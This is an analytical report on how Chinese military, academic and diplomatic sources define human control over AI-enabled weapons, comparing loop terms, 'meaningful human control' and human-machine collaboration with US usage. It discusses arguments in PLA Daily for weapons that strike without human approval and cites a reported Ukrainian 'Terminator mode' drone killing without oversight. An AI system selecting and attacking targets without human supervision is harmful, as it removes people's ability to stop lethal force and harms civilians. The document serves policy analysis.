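# Chinese terms and concepts for human control over AI-enabled weapons

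## The English-language concepts and the Chinese sources

Chinese military, academic and diplomatic texts describe the human role in AI-enabled weapons with a small set of terms. *Human in the loop* (人在回路) means that a weapon does not strike until a person approves. *Human-machine collaboration* (人机协同) means that people and machines work together and divide military tasks between them. *Meaningful human control* (有意义的人类控制) means that people must have enough information, judgment and power to control each use of force, and that merely pressing a button is not sufficient. *Controllability* (可控) means that people can direct, supervise, suspend or stop a system. Some of these terms translate English ones. Others have their own history in Chinese engineering, Communist Party doctrine or the thinking of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Party.

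The meaning of these terms matters because governments use them in negotiations. A Chinese and an American delegate can both endorse human control over weapons while thinking of quite different weapons. Any comparison has to start from the English concepts, which are less clearly defined than their constant use suggests.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Since 2019, American and Chinese experts have met in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In the American side's glossary, which Brookings (2024) published, automation and autonomy both let a machine work with little or no human supervision. Automation covers narrow, constrained tasks, while autonomy is the ability to reach a goal in a complex and unpredictable setting.

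When a commander sends an armed drone to find missile launchers along a coast, the software that keeps the drone level and steers it between waypoints is automation. The drone is autonomous to the extent that it can work out where to search, and what it is looking at, after the launchers have moved.

The "loop" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, which soldiers also call the kill chain. Three phrases describe a person's position relative to the loop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches each to a category in US policy.

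With a human *in the loop*, the drone detects what it classifies as a launcher, sends back a picture and waits for an operator's approval. The American category is "semi-autonomous", which means the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. It includes "fire and forget" missiles, which finish the attack alone after launch. In American usage, a person must therefore select the target or group of targets but need not control the weapon after launch.

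With a human *on the loop*, the drone can pick out the launcher and fire by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, it selects and attacks the target without anyone approving or supervising the attack. The Congressional Research Service equates this last arrangement with "full autonomy" and with the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, one that can select and engage targets after activation without further human action. But the official definition, as reproduced in the Brookings glossary, also includes weapons that operators supervise and can override, so it covers a drone with a human on the loop.

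One aircraft can pass through all these arrangements in a single flight. If jamming cuts the link to a supervised drone, it becomes an out-of-the-loop weapon unless its software holds fire. Jamming is also a large part of the military case for autonomy, since autonomous weapons could keep working where communications fail. The loop terms don't cover how much the person knows or how long they have to think, so an operator with three seconds to approve a blurred image still counts as in the loop.

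### Geneva and "meaningful human control"

Most of the diplomacy over that gap has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its member states, including China and the United States, have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, first in informal meetings and since 2017 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The forum works by consensus, so any determined state can hold up a text. Under its latest mandate, the expert group was to report to the treaty's Review Conference in 2026.

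The phrase "meaningful human control" came to these talks from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that began circulating papers in 2013 calling for a legal requirement of such control over individual attacks. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) gives several reasons why the phrase caught on quickly. Delegates could understand it without technical training, and they could use it without settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. It also had what the paper calls "constructive ambiguity", meaning that states could agree on the phrase while still disagreeing about weapons.

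Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre supplied the best-known attempt to give the words content, in a primer for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) put their three components before the delegates in April 2015:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Someone who approves every prompt from the drone out of habit does not.
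- Operators have enough information to ensure that the particular action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. A clear view of the launcher is too little if the camera cuts off the houses behind it.
- Engineers have designed the weapon for effective control and tested it in realistic conditions, and the operators have proper training. A drone that nobody has tried in snow fails here, however careful its operator.

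A person can be in the loop and still fall short on all of these. CNAS derived the components from how people control existing weapons, and it declined to say whether the CCW should adopt the concept or whether the concept was useful. Some states at the same meeting had already called it vague and unhelpful.

Later proposals pulled in different directions. The Netherlands favoured a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, which is a serious problem when it hunts for targets of opportunity among civilians. They prefer a scale of five levels:

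1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve.
4. A program selects and attacks under a supervisor who can abort.
5. A program does everything after activation.

They would make the two levels with the most human control the default, allow supervised autonomy for defences such as the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, and rule out the fifth level. Their scale is also more precise than the older vocabulary, in which "in the loop" covers three of the five levels. The term applies both to a drone that offers its operator six vehicles to choose from and to one that presents a single vehicle to approve or reject.

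### The three targeting duties

The lawfulness CNAS had in mind comes from international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Three of its duties apply to every attack. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at soldiers and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful method, or calling off the strike when the facts change. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three. China is a party to it. The United States is not, but it accepts versions of these duties as binding. In the example of the drone over the coast,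 the attacker must judge whether the vehicle is a launcher or a timber lorry (distinction) and whether the likely deaths in the house next door would be excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying it (proportionality), and may have to wait until the vehicle drives away from the house (precaution).

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that machines can make such assessments as well as a competent and conscientious soldier, and they point to image-recognition errors that a person would easily catch. The US government, by contrast, argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification and tracking can let weapons strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The claims are partly compatible. Better aim helps with distinction once someone has described the target correctly, but it does little to settle how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a launcher.

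### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" instead of the Article 36 phrase. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise these levels of judgment. The wording dates from the directive's first version in 2012. An American paper of 2018 explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

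A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Operators need an interface they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised autonomous weapons, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects.

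None of this puts a person in the loop. In a March note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) says that a human must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* includes a statement of the department's position that, under the same directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Both descriptions can be true only if the loop includes the officer who ordered the mission. The text of the directive supports the Congressional Research Service's narrower reading, but the looser usage shows that the English phrase has more than one meaning, which matters when interpreting Chinese sentences about people in the loop.

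The directive's status is uncertain. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, to review it every year afterwards. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and no public report of a new text had appeared by early December. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest public one and probably still applies, though the lack of a report does not confirm this.

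Congress may yet settle in law what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition and describes a Senate committee's draft that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and records of how a system selected its targets. In June it was still uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the draft.

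No treaty defines "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Western governments do not share one standard behind their different wording. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent, a bar so high that a House of Lords committee called the definition out of step with other countries. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and CSIS would extend the term from the drone to the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets. The Western texts support what China told the expert group in 2018, that both "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" were "rather general" and needed clarification.

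### Chinese sources and how much each can prove

The Chinese texts belong to a larger programme to modernize the PLA, which Chinese defence writing divides into overlapping phases: mechanization, then informatization, which built networks and precision strike, and now *intelligentization* (智能化), which is built on AI. Xi Jinping called for faster progress on this last phase in his speech to the 19th Party Congress in 2017. However, Bresnick (2024) points out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that definitions of the word remained deliberately vague. Outsiders have to infer its meaning from documents that vary widely in authority.

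Foreign Ministry papers and government white papers are the strongest evidence of national policy. The ministry's submissions to the CCW state a position that other governments can quote back to Beijing, and white papers give the position of the government as a whole. The government also writes both with foreign readers in mind. A working paper can show which prohibition China says it would accept, but not what software a PLA unit has loaded onto its drones, because the ministry does not command the PLA.

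PLA doctrine and military dictionaries come next, though they carry more authority than diplomats' statements on how officers should fight. The PLA keeps its operational regulations largely secret, so foreign researchers rely on textbooks such as the *Science of Military Strategy* and on the PLA's official dictionary of military terms. These works show the vocabulary the PLA teaches, but not which rules of engagement apply to a given weapon. They also go out of date. The edition of the dictionary that researchers usually cite is from 2011, six years before Xi's speech.

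Signed articles in *PLA Daily* carry less weight. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Party commands the armed forces, and its editors are very unlikely to print a view that the leadership has ruled out. A signed article is therefore good evidence that an idea is permissible and in circulation. But it gives only its author's opinion, and the author is often an officer writing about wars decades away or about American programmes. A prediction that machines will one day choose targets is not evidence of an order to build them.

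University and think-tank scholarship has the least authority and often the most detail. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to it. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of those, defence-industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12; the other 11 had different affiliations or gave none. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies, but he does not claim that the authors influence policy. Civilians may have no access to sensitive programmes, and officers who do may not be free to write about them. Authors censor what they submit, and state censors can remove whole publications. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treats a recommendation to develop some technology as a sign that its author thinks China lacks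 it. This approach is sensible, though it rests on inference. The articles' great advantage is that they are written for other Chinese specialists, so their authors have little reason to tailor what they say to foreigners.

A term carries more weight when it appears at several of these levels with the same meaning. Determining whether the meaning is the same is partly a translation problem, which is one reason the Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote parallel glossaries instead of a shared one. Some entries fit badly. For example, "intelligent weapons" is a natural heading in Chinese, but the American experts did not define a weapon under it and instead borrowed a US standards agency's definition of "intelligence in unmanned systems".

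Single words are equally hard to translate. 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a call for 安全 in military AI may concern accidents, hackers or both. 协同 can be translated as "collaboration", "coordination", "synergy" or "teaming", which suggest different degrees of equality between the person and the machine. 自主 is the usual word for "autonomous", but it also means "independent" or "self-reliant". Chinese industrial policy pairs it with 可控, "controllable", in the slogan 自主可控, which describes technology that China can make and maintain without foreign suppliers. If a translator renders the slogan literally as "autonomous and controllable" in an article about drones, an English reader would mistake a remark about supply chains for a promise of human control.

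## In, on and out of the loop: the 人在回路 terms

The Chinese loop phrases closely copy the English ones, which makes them easy to mistranslate. 人 means "person" or "people", and 在 means "to be at". 回路 is the ordinary word for an electrical circuit and for a feedback loop in a control system. A second set of phrases replaces 回路 with 环, "ring", which also appears in 闭环, the engineering term for "closed loop". The last character of a phrase usually gives the person's position.

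| Form with 回路 | Form with 环 | Literal meaning | Usual sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人在回路, 人在回路中 | 人在环中 | person in the loop | Weapon waits for approval |
| 人在回路上 | 人在环上 | person on, or above, the loop | Weapon acts under supervision |
| 人在回路外 | 人在环外 | person outside the loop | Weapon acts unsupervised |

Choosing 回路 or 环 does not change the meaning. Chinese engineers likewise use both 硬件在回路 and 硬件在环 for "hardware in the loop", a test that connects a real component to a simulation.

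The position characters are harder to interpret. The short form 人在回路, which has none, normally means "in the loop". But its literal meaning is only that a person is at the loop, so writers can also use it for human involvement in general. 上 is ambiguous because English speakers take "on the loop" to mean watching from above, whereas 在……上 can mean being somewhere along a route, as in 在路上, "on the road". A person 在回路上 could therefore be one of the loop's working parts. 外 clearly means outside, but a person outside the loop may have left or may still be watching.

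### Missile guidance and simulation

In a control loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with the desired value, and a motor or fin corrects the difference. The loop repeats these steps many times a second. A person is in the loop when they carry out one of the steps.

Chinese engineers use 人在回路 in this sense for guided missiles. A camera in the missile's nose sends pictures back by radio or optical fibre, and an operator picks the aim point or steers until impact. The Chinese HJ-10 anti-tank missile, which trails a fibre behind it, works this way. In 人在回路仿真, a kind of simulation that need not involve a weapon, a real pilot sits in a mock cockpit while a computer models the aircraft, so that engineers can measure how pilot and aircraft behave together.

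Engineers writing in English used "man in the loop" for decades before Article 36 began its campaign in 2013. The first Chinese use is harder to date, but it very probably also came before the ethics debate, since Chinese engineers were already using the guidance and simulation techniques that the phrase describes.

The older engineering sense does not include judgment about whether an attack should happen. The missile needs an operator because its seeker cannot reliably tell a tank from a burning lorry, and engineers can measure the operator's contribution in metres of miss distance. That measure is the same whether or not the operator knows about the family in the next building. The engineering sense also gives no reason to keep a person once a better seeker is available, so turning an operator-guided missile into a fire-and-forget one, which takes the person out of the loop, counts as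 an improvement.

The older sense, though, involves more human control in one respect. The operator of a fibre-guided missile can still turn it away in the last seconds, while the American "semi-autonomous" category requires only that a person has selected the target before launch.

The engineer's approach still appears in recent Chinese research. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a 2025 review that covers military, medical and driving applications, sorts decisions into human-led, machine-led and collaborative ones, according to the task and the relationship between person and machine. It treats machine-led decisions as one option, suited to some tasks but not others.

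### Two articles of March 2022

In March 2022 *PLA Daily* (解放军报) published two articles, twelve days apart, on the human role in uncrewed warfare. CNA, an American research organisation that runs a research centre for the US Navy, summarised both in *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022).

In the earlier one, Yan Ke, Yang Kuo and Shi Tongbo treat "human in the loop" as an intermediate stage, in which computers take over some command work and interact a great deal with people. As AI improves, computers can do more of this work reliably, and people come to trust their decisions. Armed forces then move to "human on the loop", where commanders no longer control the systems directly but can step in if the operation needs a change of direction, target or speed.

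CNA translates the title as "Human-on-the-Loop: The Development Trend of Intelligentized Command Systems". The Chinese title begins 人在环外, literally "person outside the loop". CNA's translation fits the content, since a commander who can redirect a weapon is still supervising it. The authors probably pictured the commander standing outside a loop that machines now run and intervening when necessary. But a word-for-word translation would suggest that *PLA Daily* had forecast weapons with no human supervision, and a search for 人在环上 would miss the article. Readers therefore can't match the English labels to the Chinese ones by the position character alone.

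Their "in the loop" also differs from the usual term because it describes how much of the work computers do, not whether a human approves before firing. A staff system that drafts three attack plans for a general to choose from would qualify, regardless of what the missiles did afterwards. The full title refers to 指挥决策系统, "command and decision-making systems", so the loop covers the decisions made in a headquarters, a much broader scope than the decision to fire.

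The three authors want both arrangements to present information in easily understood forms. They expect three-dimensional displays and virtual reality to replace flat screens, and speech and brain-machine interfaces to replace typed commands. Their wish for clarity overlaps with CNAS's condition that operators have enough information. But CNAS meant enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, while the authors' aim, in CNA's summary, is ease of use.

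Xiao Xingfu, of the PLA Naval Research Academy, wrote the second article. Xiao accepts the usual argument that uncrewed systems are useful because they can enter dangerous or extreme environments, stay there for a long time and cost little. But Xiao argues that people remain fundamental, however autonomous the systems become. Before a mission, people plan it and decide when and how to use the machines. During it, they redirect the machines as conditions change, because autonomous capabilities are still limited. Afterwards, they assess the results and adjust the next operation. People must also write algorithms that keep the systems within the laws of war, and be able to monitor the systems and intervene.

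The Chinese title, 高度关注无人作战中的有人建设, plays on 无人 ("uncrewed", literally "no person") and 有人 ("crewed", literally "having a person"). 建设 means building something up, so the subject is partly personnel. Xiao proposes incentives to keep trained operators in the service and a unified training programme with extra courses in AI.

The two articles in CNA's summary are less opposed than they can look. Xiao does not ask for a person to approve each strike. An operator who monitors and can intervene is on the loop, which is where Yan Ke and the others expect operators to end up. The articles differ over why the person stays. In the first, the human role shrinks as people come to trust the machines. Xiao ties the need to redirect machines to present technical limits, so that need could also shrink, but keeps planning, legal constraint and the power to intervene whatever the technology can do.

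### The same newspaper in late 2026

*PLA Daily* still publishes articles with both emphases. *关注无人精确毁伤作战* ("Attention to uncrewed precision-destruction operations"), by Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng (29 October 2026), goes further than either 2022 article. Wang and Yan recommend large numbers of cheap, expendable drones that depend less on orders from the rear. They want the swarm to judge the situation, assign targets and attack by itself, and they give no role to a supervisor at the moment of attack.

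Five weeks later, *PLA Daily*'s *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) ("How command skill can meet the challenge of algorithms") called human intelligence irreplaceable in decisions about war. In its account, algorithms are good at fast calculation, pattern recognition and handling masses of information, while people understand complex situations, make value judgments and bear final responsibility.

Despite their apparent disagreement, both articles could be describing the same operation. "Decisions about war" can mean the decision to launch a swarm against an air-defence network, and a general can bear final responsibility for an attack even if nobody approved or watched the individual strikes.

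*PLA Daily*'s 18 October article *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (2026) ("Drawing combat power from 'flexible command'") recommends 动态授权, "dynamic authorisation", provided that command stays centralised and unified. The article is about making headquarters more resilient, force groupings more flexible and command procedures faster, so the phrase more probably refers to authority passing between human commanders than to a drone receiving permission to fire as conditions change.

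### The case for moving from "in" to "on"

Chinese arguments for relaxing approval are based on combat speed, the number of platforms, jammed links and the limits of the human operator. Most replies to these arguments have also appeared in *PLA Daily*.

The argument from speed is that if the enemy needs only seconds to strike, a side that waits for an operator's approval may lose its weapons before it can use them. *PLA Daily* (2021) put one cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020, where drones carried both the sensor and the weapon, detection and strike were almost simultaneous. Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, report that experts expect 发现即摧毁, "to find is to destroy",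 to become normal.

These figures only weakly support removing the approval step. Between 1991 and 2003 the cycle shortened by a factor of more than 400 while people still authorised strikes. The Turkish TB2 drones that did much of the damage in Nagorno-Karabakh had remote crews. Faster communications and the pairing of sensor and weapon on one aircraft can explain much of the gain in speed. A human decision becomes the bottleneck only when every other step takes seconds, as when a ship defends itself against incoming missiles, and is much less of a constraint when a drone is circling over a parked launcher.

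A contributor to *PLA Daily* (2020) made a different objection, that speed is itself dangerous. On a fully automated battlefield, AI would lock on to everything from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war began. Opponents would have less time to respond, so each would be more tempted to strike first. The contributor added that states may speed up even if they accept this objection, because no great power dares to fall behind. This puts them all in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's safest choice leaves everyone worse off.

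More platforms leave an operator less time for each decision. If a hundred drones each reported one target a minute, an operator who approved the strikes one by one would have 0.6 seconds for each. Pei and Shi cite a Swedish exercise in which one soldier ran a hundred drones in autonomous formation. The 2020 article counters that several sides' AI systems in one battle make the environment more complex, and that conflicts between them make each system more fragile and accidents more likely. Operators are therefore least able to check the machines when checks are most needed.

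Jamming provides the best military reason for autonomy. In July 2021 a contributor to *PLA Daily* described drone and counter-drone operations as a contest in which the defender has comparatively many tools, so planners can't assume that a drone will fly undisturbed. Wang and Yan propose spreading a swarm over many nodes so that when the enemy destroys some of them or breaks a link, the others fill the gap, rebuild the network and continue the attack.

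An enemy can still interfere with an autonomous drone, however. The 2020 article points out that armies routinely break into and sabotage each other's systems, and that algorithms trained on large amounts of data remain vulnerable to poisoned data. An enemy who can jam the link may also be able to deceive the drone about its target, and without the link no operator will notice.

The argument based on the operator's limits starts with the flood of data. The May 2021 article called decisions based on a commander's experience alone "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). A contributor to *PLA Daily* (April 2023) wrote about crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles that fight together. The contributor wanted the uncrewed ones to hold formation, evade threats and carry out orders with relative autonomy. Uncrewed platforms had little autonomy then, and the contributor saw complete reliance on the crews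 to control them as a problem in a fast and confusing fight.

The December 2026 article answers that people contribute judgment, which is different from speed. *PLA Daily*'s *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("A look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"), published in November, adds that uncertainty remains in command, and that AI has spread it through every link of the chain in a less visible form. An unsure staff officer can say so, but a clean icon on a screen may give the commander no hint of doubt.

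*PLA Daily* (2019) gave a more reassuring answer, arguing that intelligent weapons don't reduce the human role because people have transferred some of their own functions into them. This is true of planning and programming. But a programmer working months earlier can't take account of a school bus that has just stopped beside the target.

Yan Ke and the others also assume that machines will become more reliable and that people will therefore trust them. Trust can grow without good reason, for instance after fifty uneventful exercises against an enemy who never tried to deceive the system. The 2020 article doubted that developers could guarantee robust and predictable behaviour in war. *PLA Daily*'s *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military rules before algorithms") argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by themselves, because armies also had to change their organisation, tactics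 and command. By that reasoning, better AI does not by itself determine whether a person will be in, on or out of the loop.

The main weakness of the argument is that its premises, if they hold, count against "on the loop" nearly as much as against "in the loop". An operator who has 0.6 seconds to approve a strike has no longer to veto one. Someone too overwhelmed by the data to approve strikes will not cope better when supervising with the same data. A jammed link prevents supervision as well as approval. The premises therefore lead towards weapons with no supervision at all. Anyone who wants to keep a person "on the loop" needs a further reason, such as Xiao's requirement that people monitor the system and be able to intervene.

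### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an armed drone finds a vehicle that its software classifies as a missile launcher. The drone sends back a picture, but jamming cuts the radio link before anyone replies.

With a human in the loop, the drone must hold fire if the link fails before the operator approves the strike. It may circle, keep tracking the vehicle or fly home, but silence does not count as approval. The case is harder if the operator approved the strike two seconds before the link failed. The ordinary definition lets the drone finish the attack, even if a bus pulls up in the meantime. But the loop is broken in the older guidance sense, because nobody can correct the aim any more.

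With a human on the loop, the drone could have fired without waiting for a reply while the link worked. Once the link fails, the supervisor can no longer monitor or stop the drone, and the term does not specify what should happen next. On a strict reading, the drone's permission to attack ends when the link fails, so it must hold fire until contact returns. On a loose reading, permission given at the start of the mission lasts until someone withdraws it, so the drone may strike. A drone that does so is out of the loop in practice, whatever term its manual uses. Yan Ke and the others include the commander's option to intervene in their description, which favours the strict reading. Xiao's requirement also favours it, although an algorithm could satisfy part of that requirement by holding fire automatically when contact fails.

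With the human out of the loop, the drone attacks if its program classifies the vehicle as a valid target, regardless of the jamming.

Wang and Yan come closest to this last answer. Some of their proposals would restore human control, since a swarm that reroutes its messages through other drones might reconnect the operator. But they also want the swarm to keep attacking when links break and to rely less on the rear to judge and assign targets, so a drone built that way would probably fire.

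Western writers have reached similar conclusions from the war in Ukraine. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, calls human approval of every strike "effectively dead" and proposes making commanders responsible instead for choosing the drone's program and marking its area on a map. In its example, the drone could then fire on a launcher inside that area. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones switched into a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. In both cases, a person makes the decisive choice before the drone has found a target.

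### Forecast, preference or rule

Yan Ke and colleagues forecast a move from "in" to "on" the loop, which CNA's account attributes to improvements in technology and growing trust. Their title contains 发展趋势, "development trend". They set no date for the move and name no weapon that has made it. They also don't say whether a unit with an unreliable system should wait.

Wang and Yan tell their readers what to build and how to use it, and they present autonomous swarms as necessary for high-end war. Their article is signed commentary, so it does not show that any unit has adopted the idea.

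*Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), a translated article from the PLA Navy's newspaper, builds on Xi Jinping's call at the 20th Party Congress to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". Xi's instruction is much more authoritative than any *PLA Daily* article, but it does not mention the operator's place in the loop, so a remotely piloted drone and a fully autonomous one could both satisfy it.

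Evidence of Chinese practice is limited and getting old. In *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, Hsieh (2020) judged that the PLA was still at an early stage of observing, exploring and testing intelligentized warfare. The American analyst Elsa Kania (2020) examined weapons specifically and concluded that nobody could assess with high confidence whether, when or how far China had fielded systems with greater autonomy. The PLA has since displayed much more uncrewed equipment, but observers can't tell from a drone's appearance in a parade whether its software waits for human approval.

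None of these texts makes the sequence a rule. A rule would specify which weapons may fire without approval, who may authorise that and what a drone must do when its link fails. If the PLA has such rules, they are probably in its secret operational regulations. The closest thing to a public rule is the Chinese diplomats' test of whether people can intervene at any time.

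## Human-machine collaboration and the division of tasks

*Human-machine collaboration* (人机协同) describes who does which job, while the loop terms describe where a person stands in relation to a decision. 人机 joins "person" and "machine," and soldiers also use 协同 for units acting together. In their April 2023 *PLA Daily* article on crewed and uncrewed forces, Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong of the National Defense University still apply 协同 to traditional coordination, in which each unit enters the battlefield at a planned time and then works largely on its own. Applied to a person and a machine, 协同 means that two unlike partners split a task so that they do it better together than either could alone.

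Chinese authors use several neighbouring terms, often loosely. The armed drone looking for missile launchers shows how they differ.

| Term | English | What it describes | With the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人机交互 | human-machine interaction | Exchange of information | The operator marks a search area and the drone sends pictures |
| 人机协同 | human-machine collaboration | Division of a shared task | The drone searches and the operator judges what it has found |
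| 人机融合 | human-machine fusion | Human and machine reasoning joined in one decision process | The software revises its assessment when the operator doubts it |
| 人机混合智能 | human-machine hybrid intelligence | The combined intelligence, or the technology that produces it | Operator and software count as one decision-making system |
| 有人/无人协同 | crewed-uncrewed teaming | Cooperation between vehicles with and without people on board | A piloted aircraft leads the drone |

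Interaction is the easiest term to separate from the rest. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published its own glossary, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The glossary defines interaction as the input and output of information between users and a computer system to complete tasks together. Speech recognition and virtual reality fall under this term. Collaboration requires some interaction, but a person can interact with a cash machine without forming a team with it. The glossary has no entry for collaboration, although the idea is one of the most common in Chinese writing on military AI.

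Authors disagree about how fusion and collaboration relate. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* treats fusion as the broad category and collaboration as only one form of it, in which the partners have complementary strengths and cooperate as equals. *Hybrid intelligence* overlaps with both. *Research on Cooperative Combat Based on Man-machine Combination Intelligence* (2024), by Shan Shizhuo, Pei Tianyi and Liu Zexuan of a PLA unit in Huludao and a Beijing engineering institute, describes a technology that combines human and machine intelligence "organically" for decisions in naval combat. They expect it to speed up decisions, improve situational awareness and make better use of resources. Replacing their term with "fusion" would change the meaning very little.

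Crewed-uncrewed teaming is more concrete because it concerns vehicles. Zhao and Lü require that the crewed and uncrewed platforms exchange information directly and that the crewed one plans and controls the formation. They distinguish three grades by what the crewed side can do:

1. It receives data straight from the drone's sensors.
2. It also controls the drone's payload, such as a camera or weapon.
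3. It controls both the payload and the drone's movements.

They advise against always choosing the highest grade. A long-range artillery unit working with a reconnaissance drone needs only the drone's data, and a control station in the rear can keep flying it. If the gunners also had to steer the drone, they would have less attention for their guns. The example is sensible, and it shows that the authors treat control as a workload to place where it least harms the unit's performance.

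Writers outside China apply these terms even more broadly. In *Human enhancement with Chinese characteristics*, Vogl (2025) finds that Chinese military authors rarely use the phrase "human enhancement" and mostly write of 人机协同 (human-machine collaboration) instead. She then uses that term for brain-machine interfaces, which have a more exact Chinese name, 脑机接口. A headset that turns a soldier's brain signals into commands for one drone and a program that runs a hundred drones for one technician could both count as human-machine collaboration, although the person's role is very different in each.

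### Qian Xuesen and the combination of people and computers

Several Chinese scientists trace the idea of joining people and computers to Qian Xuesen, a founder of China's missile programme who later worked on systems science. They associate him with the phrase 人机结合, "human-machine combination". Dai Ruwei (2004), in *Man-Computer Cooperative Intelligent Science and Intelligent Technology*, connects the phrase with two state projects, Japan's fifth-generation computer and the intelligent-computer part of China's 863 programme for high technology. The projects changed researchers' view of how to automate intelligence. Qian, who had written with Dai on complex systems, concluded from them that researchers should study intelligent systems combining people and machines.

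Qian's version of such a system was *metasynthesis* (综合集成), a method for problems too complex for a single model. *Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering* (Wang Danli, Zheng Nan and Liu Chenglin, 2021) describes how a research institute in China's space industry applied it to price subsidies and wages. The researchers combined people's experience and knowledge with data, and worked from a qualitative understanding towards a quantitative one. The method grew into a "hall for workshop", an organised setting for such deliberation. Hu Xiaofeng and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University later designed a version for military strategic decisions.

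In *On Qian Xuesen's Theory of Metasynthetic Wisdom* (2002), Qian Xuemin says that people in Qian Xuesen's scheme must use the combined human-machine system of thinking and work hard to acquire broad knowledge, reason well and test their ideas in practice. This role suits a panel of economists with weeks to discuss grain prices, but it suits an operator much less well if they must judge a blurred picture of a vehicle before it drives away.

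Chen Ying and Lu Yongxiang (1995), in *人机一体化系统科学与技术* ("The science and technology of human-machine integrated systems"), came closer to the present idea of collaboration. They wanted people and machines to perceive, decide and work together, with each doing what it does best. Their approach puts the human at the centre but also treats human and machine as equal partners, which leaves open what happens when they disagree.

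Qian is a plausible source of the PLA's current term, but not the only one. The 2025 review of human-machine fusion cites a speech of his, but it also cites *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a 1960 paper by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Zhao and Lü take their model of a commander managing several drones from a foreign system. *Between the Human and the Machinic* (2025), an essay on Qian and AI, cautions that textbooks are only now, in retrospect, giving him a chapter in the history of Chinese AI, and that his importance to it shouldn't be taken for granted. It seems safest to credit him with making the combination of people and machines a respectable research programme in China.

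### A good team with little human control

Human-machine collaboration concerns which tasks each does best, while control concerns who may decide on an action and who may stop it. Suppose that software working alone finds nine of ten hidden launchers, an operator working alone finds six, and the two together find all ten when the software searches and the operator checks only the doubtful pictures. This is excellent collaboration, but the team would find the same ten launchers whether the operator could veto a strike or only labeled pictures for a machine that would fire regardless.

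An operator can also have a great deal of control but use little of what the software can do, for example by flying one drone by hand and approving every shot.

The 2025 review classifies systems separately by who leads the work and by the person's position relative to the loop. It describes a person on the loop as having the same power to decide as the machine, but also as being able to step in. This is odd, because a supervisor who can overrule the machine has more power than it does.

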